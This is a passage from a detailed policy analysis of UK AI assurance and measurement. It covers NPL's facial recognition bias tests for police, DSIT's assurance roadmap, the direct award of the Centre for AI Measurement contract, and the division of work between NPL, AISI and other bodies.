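NPL did not choose the threshold at which police searched the database. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, citing internal documents, that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold to reduce the bias. The share of searches that produced a potential match then fell from 56% to 14%, forces complained, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

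The Home Office and the council refused to tell the two journalists what the current threshold was. But the Home Office says that at the operational setting the software finds a true match in over 99% of searches where one exists. In NPL's test, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.8 or lower, where the differences in false matches were large. This suggests that the Home Office understates the bias by saying it occurs "in a limited set of circumstances", although the images in real searches differ from NPL's.

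The forces had an operational reason for wanting more leads. By November 2025 they had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. According to Wilding and Boffey, nobody knows how many people the police questioned after a false match. The APCC, which represents police and crime commissioners, said the absence of evidence of harm was "more by luck than design".

The deputy commissioner of the ICO, the data protection regulator, said in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (5 December 2025) that the ICO had heard of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. NPL's results had therefore been available to the people running the system for more than a year before they reached the ICO, a delay that better measurement could not have prevented.

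In response, the Home Office asked the police inspectorate to investigate and bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia, which NPL (2025) also tested. The Home Office says police can use the new algorithm at settings with no significant demographic variation. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, promised new safeguards and an independent watchdog for police use of the technology. Until then, forces had no legal standard for accuracy and took different approaches, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*.

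In a third test, *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), NPL used the same volunteers and video but applied an outside limit, a College of Policing guideline that false alerts should usually affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 people passing the camera. The software's threshold scale differs from those of the other systems. At a setting of 50 with a watchlist of 18,000, NPL expected false alerts on 0.27% of passes by Black women, or about 1 in 375, and judged the system not equitable.

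With a watchlist of 1,800, the expected rate fell to 0.027% and NPL judged the same software equitable at the same setting. A shorter watchlist reduces false alerts for everyone, but under NPL's scaling method the ratio between the groups stays the same. Calling the second case equitable is therefore a judgement about how much harm matters, which NPL made using a limit set by the police's professional body. The 0.27% estimate for the longer watchlist has a standard error of 0.17 percentage points, so the true rate could be below that limit.

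NPL did account carefully for another source of uncertainty. Each volunteer walked past the cameras about ten times, and repeated passes by the same person are not independent tests, so NPL calculated a rate for each person before averaging over the group. At a setting of 40, this gave a standard error of 2.3 percentage points for Black women's false alert rate. Treating their roughly 600 passes as independent would have given about 1.2 points, making the result look almost twice as precise as it was.

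### When nobody agrees what to measure

Facial recognition suits metrology because a match is either the right person or not. Many properties people want from AI cannot be checked against a right answer. Levene and colleagues acknowledge that the definition of fairness is "disputed" and that there is no clear consensus on how to measure explainability, since a clinician may understand an explanation that a patient cannot. If people disagree about what is being measured, a precise figure with a stated uncertainty may only make one side's definition seem more authoritative than it is.

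Even with face recognition, as with the X-ray tool, the verdict on bias depends on which error one counts. In the Corsight test at a setting of 55, White men had the lowest recognition rate and Black women had the highest rate of false alerts, although neither difference was statistically significant. NPL gave more weight to false alerts because they may lead an officer to stop somebody, which is a sensible reason but comes from policing rather than measurement science.

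NPL replies that defining the quantity is part of the work. NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* lists "methods for defining what is being measured" among the new Centre's tasks. In an earlier report, MS 62, NPL argued that any evaluation of trustworthiness should fit the context in which the system will operate. This is a good answer for systems with a narrow purpose, because NPL can report several error rates for each group, show how they change with the settings, and leave the choice between them to people with the authority to make it. In 2021, CDEI wanted much the same for bias.

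The reply is much less convincing for general-purpose models. A chatbot may draft a legal letter and then answer a question about medicine, so testers have no obvious population of cases to sample. Properties such as honesty are also hard to define. One tester might count false statements, while another might count failures to admit doubt. Levene and colleagues suggest adding truthfulness to their principles because of generative AI, but offer no metric for it. The specialist bodies have not settled these questions either. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes an international network that has refocused on strengthening the science behind such tests.

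NPL could make progress by measuring something narrower. If a hospital used a chatbot to summarise discharge notes, clinicians could agree on what counts as a missing prescription, and NPL could help them measure how often this happens and estimate the uncertainty in that rate. The results would be useful for that task, but the hospital would learn very little from them about whether to trust the same model with another task.

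## The Centre for AI Measurement and the division of work in 2026

NPL wrote its DSIT-funded life cycle report and tested facial recognition for the police and the Home Office as separate projects. In January 2026 DSIT gave it a four-year programme, the Centre for AI Measurement. The policy behind the programme is the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* of 3 September 2025, which does not name NPL. The roadmap's main proposal concerns the people who carry out assurance, and much less of the document covers how they should measure.

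### Four barriers and a profession

DSIT wrote the roadmap to help third-party assurers, the firms that check AI systems they did not build or buy. DSIT thought problems with quality, skills, access to information and innovation were holding these firms back.

Buyers had no easy way to tell good assurance from bad. Several organisations already sold certificates of competence in AI assurance, but UKAS had accredited none of them. Assurers also struggled to hire, because the work combines machine learning, law and governance. In research with the Alan Turing Institute, DSIT found that firms trained their auditors in-house and that newcomers had no clear route into the job.

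The hospital's auditor may need access to the X-ray tool's training data, the model itself and a record of every update since its release. The developer may refuse, or may put patient data at risk by handing over far more than the auditor needs. DSIT mentioned one remedy, a secure environment where an evaluator can examine a system without exposing confidential material. AISI has piloted this with the AI company Anthropic and with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software.

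The last barrier was that AI was advancing faster than the methods for testing it, and firms had little market incentive to invest in new methods.

DSIT considered three ways to raise quality: certifying individual assurers, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting their firms. It excluded the certification of AI products, so none of the three would give the hospital a certificate for the X-ray tool.

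Under process certification, an auditor could show that its bias audit follows a published method, and customers would know what they were buying. DSIT was put off by the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products. Approval took six months to a year on average, and the cost kept many firms out. Assurance services are often bespoke, and good practice is still changing. A certificate might imply agreement on a method when there is none, and would make it harder for an assurer to improve the method.

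A similar difficulty arose in accrediting firms. Their services varied too much for one set of requirements, and there were few standards for accredited bodies to work from.

A profession can start with less agreement about methods. DSIT's model was the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets out the skills and conduct expected of people working in cyber security, but DSIT thought a regulated professional body would be premature. It proposed to begin with a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a map of the information that assurers need. Certification or registration of individuals would follow, perhaps with auditors first.

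This order was reasonable for a young market, but it did not solve the measurement problem. Two well-trained auditors who follow the code of ethics can still report different detection rates for the same tool. DSIT held back from certification largely because the methods and standards were not ready, and training more people will not be enough to develop them.

Work on methods came under innovation. DSIT announced an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new ways to identify and address the risks of highly capable AI systems. The fund was much larger than the Fairness Innovation Challenge of 2024, which had shared just over £500,000 among four teams working on bias audits. DSIT promised to open the fund for applications in spring 2026.

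### A contract without competition

On 7 January 2026, before any round had opened, DSIT gave notice in *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026) that it intended to award a contract directly to NPL. It signed on 21 January. The contract notice that followed on 12 February, also titled *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), puts the value at £10.5 million before VAT and £12.6 million with it. The contract runs from 1 April 2026 to 31 March 2030 and gives NPL four tasks:

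- set up a centre of excellence that speeds up the creation of new tools for testing AI systems;
- run research on good practice, evaluation and performance measures, with a focus on highly capable systems;
- help industry to develop, validate and verify new assurance products and services;
- coordinate the sharing of knowledge among assurers, measurement scientists and international partners.

DSIT justified the direct award by "the absence of competition for technical reasons" and the lack of reasonable alternatives. It did not explain the technical reasons in either notice. They are easy to guess for part of the work, since only NPL combines the UK's measurement references with a seat among the world's national metrology institutes. They are harder to see for tasks such as supporting assurance companies or coordinating the sector, for which the Alan Turing Institute, BSI or a university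 group could plausibly have bid.

DSIT also owned all of NPL, its supplier, and had a representative on NPL's board, according to NPL's annual report. Both notices record that DSIT prepared a conflicts assessment but give no details.

The targets are modest. Each year, NPL must produce at least three research outputs and hold at least three events or other external engagements. It also needs at least three collaborative research projects or industry events in total, and about as many training or outreach events for schools, small companies or communities. NPL reports on these targets every 12 months.

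All of these targets measure activity. NPL could meet every one with a few papers, some workshops and a visit to a school, even if no auditor used its methods. A target closer to the Centre's purpose would be the number of assurers who use a method it has published, or how closely their results agree when they test the same system. These outcomes take longer to appear than papers, which may be why DSIT left them out, but four years is long enough to expect some.

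The sum is also small relative to NPL's revenue. Spread evenly, it comes to about £2.6 million a year, or 1.3% of the £200.8 million NPL reported for 2025.

### What happened to the open round

The contract probably used most of the fund. ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* describes the £10.5 million Centre as part of the £11 million fund, and NPL called it a "cornerstone" of the fund when it announced the Centre on 29 January. About £500,000 remained for everybody else if both figures exclude VAT, but if the fund also had to cover VAT, the contract cost more than the entire fund.

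Yet that same month, DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a progress update on the government's wider AI programme, listed the fund and the Centre side by side and repeated that the first round would open in spring. The department may have been referring to additional money, or it may have copied the sentence from the roadmap, where the wording is nearly identical.

It is unclear whether the round opened. Companies may instead get support through the Centre. NPL told people interested in its November launch that they would hear about "future funding and support opportunities". If so, NPL would distribute public money to assurance firms, some of which might compete with it in testing.

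### The call for evidence and the launch

In September 2026, five months into the contract, NPL opened a call for evidence on AI testing, evaluation and assurance, which closed on 9 October. Crick (2026), in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*, explains that the answers would help decide which testing problems the Centre tackles first. NPL asked all respondents about gaps in capability, the barriers to closing them, and where public support would add value. It wanted to hear from buyers and regulators as well as developers and assurers, and limited the call to technical matters such as methods, measures and testing infrastructure.

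Asking buyers was sensible because they can know things that a laboratory does not. The hospital, for example, knows that nobody has tested the X-ray tool on images from its portable machines. Crick urged respondents to describe cases like this, where a decision depends on something they cannot test. However, open calls tend to attract the people with most to gain, who here include firms hoping for support. The form also had no category for media, sport or the creative industries, so respondents from those sectors had to choose "Other".

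NPL scheduled the Centre's official launch for 10 November 2026 at its Teddington site, with 20 minutes on the agenda for the Centre's mission, scope and strategy. The event was fully booked. NPL described a programme with three parts: the measurement science behind AI testing, support for companies trying new assurance methods in real conditions, and coordination across the sector. These parts are essentially a condensed version of the contract's four tasks.

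Two short talks were closer to the laboratory's own work. James Adams, who works on NPL's facial recognition tests, was to speak on moving "from frameworks to protocols", and Paul Duncan, NPL's technical lead for the AI Standards Hub, on measurement protocols in action. Under a framework such as the life cycle report, a developer should consider fairness and choose a suitable metric. A protocol would specify which images to collect and how many, who labels them, what to do when two radiologists disagree, and how to calculate the uncertainty of the result, so that another laboratory could repeat the test. CDEI had asked for documents like this in 2021.

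By early December NPL did not appear to have published the Centre's strategy, any of its protocols or the findings from the call for evidence. This was not yet a failure, since the contract was eight months old and had more than three years left.

### The consortium, UKAS and BSI

Another group, the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, took on the roadmap's plan for a profession. DSIT convened it in June 2026, and it is led by BCS, the professional body for computing. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists the founding members as BCS, UKAS, BSI, NPL, the Ada Lovelace Institute (a research institute that studies data and AI), the Chartered Quality Institute and two independent experts, Adam Leon Smith and Wendy Hall. The consortium will sit for an initial year.

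It has five workstreams, and BCS's *AI assurance* sets out what each should deliver that year. They cover skills, a code of ethics with a registration process, information access, data standards and international compatibility, and the longer-term growth of the profession. None of them is tasked with developing test methods. NPL's chief executive, Peter Thompson, said the institute would help shape a profession "grounded in rigorous measurement, standards and evidence". In practice this probably means ensuring that the skills framework requires auditors to know how to state the uncertainty of a result.

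techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) gives the intended split. BCS leads on the profession, NPL and AISI "anchor the innovation and measurement work", and techUK brings in companies through an industry advisory group. AISI is not one of the consortium's founding members, so the two bodies that are supposed to anchor measurement together do not have equal places in it.

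Some people have roles in several of these bodies. Hall is an independent expert in the consortium and NPL's strategic adviser on AI. Smith is deputy chair of the UK's national AI standards committee and was a panellist at the Centre's launch. Stacie Hoffmann, who heads the Centre, used to be head of digital standards at DSIT, where she oversaw the AI Standards Hub. These overlaps should make coordination easier, but they also mean that most of the people who know the Centre's work well have a stake in it, which makes outside criticism more valuable.

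UKAS and BSI are closer to the market. When DSIT wrote the roadmap, UKAS was piloting accreditation for bodies that certify AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001. An accredited certificate would give the hospital evidence that the developer manages its AI work properly, but it would not show how many cancers the tool misses.

BSI sells performance testing that checks algorithms and data sets to verify that a system works as intended. It uses ISO/IEC 24027 to keep its measurements of bias consistent. BSI also helps to write the standards on which its tests are based, while NPL develops test methods and intends to sell testing too. At present, a buyer would have no simple way to compare a BSI result with an NPL one.

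NPL has experience with that kind of question in other fields. NPL reports that the four-year cycle of UKAS assessments it completed in 2025 included ISO 17043, the standard for organisations that run proficiency tests. In these tests, several laboratories measure the same item and the organiser compares their answers. For AI, NPL could send the same X-ray tool and instructions to five assurers. If the detection rates they measured differed by more than their stated uncertainties allow, at least one of them would have left out a source of error. Buyers would learn more about an assurer's work from this comparison than from a certificate of training, and running it would suit NPL better than most of the coordination tasks in its contract.

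### Regulators and the new department

Regulators still decide what is acceptable in their own sectors, and NPL's contract gives it no role in those decisions. The decisions have become more pressing for hospitals because AI now assists with a third of NHS chest X-rays, or 2.4 million scans, according to DSIT. The medicines regulator has started a second phase of its AI Airlock, in which it works with companies on the problems of regulating AI as a medical device, including assistants that take clinical notes and suggest diagnoses. The Financial Conduct Authority runs a similar scheme with the chipmaker Nvidia, in which firms can experiment with AI using better data and technical help.

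These schemes need measurements, such as how often a note-taking assistant leaves out a drug allergy. The Centre plans to work with regulators (Horton, 2026, *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement*), but a regulator is free to use other methods or develop its own.

Responsibility inside government changed during the year. DSIT had written the roadmap, signed the contract, convened the consortium and owned NPL. After the 2026 reorganisation, NPL listed Catherine Page of the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade as the government keynote speaker for the launch. She leads the department's work on AI adoption across the economy and the growth of the UK's AI sector.

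Her presence suggests that the new department has taken over assurance policy, though not necessarily that it manages the contract or holds the shares in NPL. If it has also inherited accreditation policy from the old Department for Business and Trade, one department would now be responsible for most of the national quality infrastructure. That could help with a problem this policy has had since 2021, which is that different teams have dealt with AI assurance and measurement. But a department whose AI brief is adoption and growth may value the Centre mainly for getting products to market, even though a good test sometimes shows that a product should not be sold.

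### AISI or NPL as the anchor

A week after the launch, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) argued in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI should anchor the UK's assurance market and that no other public body was better placed to do it. They did not mention NPL or the Centre, which suggests that the Centre had attracted little attention.

AISI tests advanced models before release but has no legal power to demand access to them. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it can no longer count on that access and should make itself useful in other ways.

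In the assurance market, they see two roles for AISI. Its free software for writing and running tests of AI models, called Inspect, already has users in several other national institutes, and could become the common tool of the industry. New assurance firms would spend less on building their own, and could hire people who already know it. AISI could also help the government to buy assurance, especially for critical infrastructure, where the buyer may insist on a domestic firm. It would set the requirements, and UKAS would then "certify" the firms that meet them. (UKAS accredits and does not certify, so the scheme would need either a certifier in between or a form of accreditation written for these firms.)

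DSIT reports that the 2025 Spending Review gave AISI £240 million, nearly 23 times the value of the Centre's contract, and that AISI had more than 100 researchers and had tested 30 advanced models by January 2026. AISI also chairs the international network on AI measurement and evaluation. In a government release on that network, AISI's interim director, Adam Beaumont, spoke of the need for "rigorous, practical ways of testing advanced AI", and NPL describes its own Centre in much the same terms.

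Cavanaugh and Camilleri overstate how much of the market has grown up around AISI. They credit that part of the market with 12,500 jobs and more than £1 billion a year, but those are DSIT's figures for every supplier of AI assurance in the UK. Most of those suppliers are AI developers and diversified firms, and many sell services unrelated to the risks AISI studies.

DSIT suggested otherwise in the roadmap, writing that AISI's work focuses on security risks from advanced AI and on evaluations by developers, "as opposed to assurance across the entire AI value chain". The hospital's X-ray tool falls well outside that focus, as do recruitment software and most of the other products that businesses buy. Cavanaugh and Camilleri concede that AISI would need a wider mandate, which ministers would have to grant deliberately, and warn against overstretching its technical staff. Checking whether two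 auditors measure bias in the same way would be a very different job from AISI's existing work of watching for AI-enabled cyber attacks.

NPL's scope is wider than AISI's, but by less than it first appears, because NPL's contract focuses its research on highly capable systems, where AISI is strongest and measurement is hardest. NPL's methods work best on narrow tools whose outputs can be checked against a right answer, and the Centre could neglect these tools to pursue funding for work on more capable systems.

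The other argument for NPL is independence. Thompson wants the Centre to become an "independent national resource". NPL is only somewhat more independent of the government than AISI is. It is a separate company, and six of its nine non-executive directors count as independent, but the board answers to the government as shareholder. NPL is independent of the companies that sell AI in the sense that matters most, since it has no AI product of its own to promote. Its contract puts some strain on this independence, because NPL is to help firms develop assurance products and also help validate them. If NPL helps to design a bias audit and then confirms that the audit works, it is partly assessing its own work. It could reduce the problem by using separate teams and publishing the results whatever they are. Publication matters in any case, because the regulator received NPL's findings from the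 facial recognition tests more than a year after the police did.

Dividing the work between AISI and NPL could make more sense than treating either as the anchor. AISI has the better software and far more experience with advanced models. NPL knows how to check whether different testers get the same answer. A shared tool does not guarantee this, because two firms can both use Inspect and still choose different questions and scoring rules. It is harder to decide who should set the requirements that an assurance firm must meet to win public contracts. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would give AISI a large part in this, but for a hospital's X-ray tool the medicines regulator and the NHS have a better claim than AISI or NPL.
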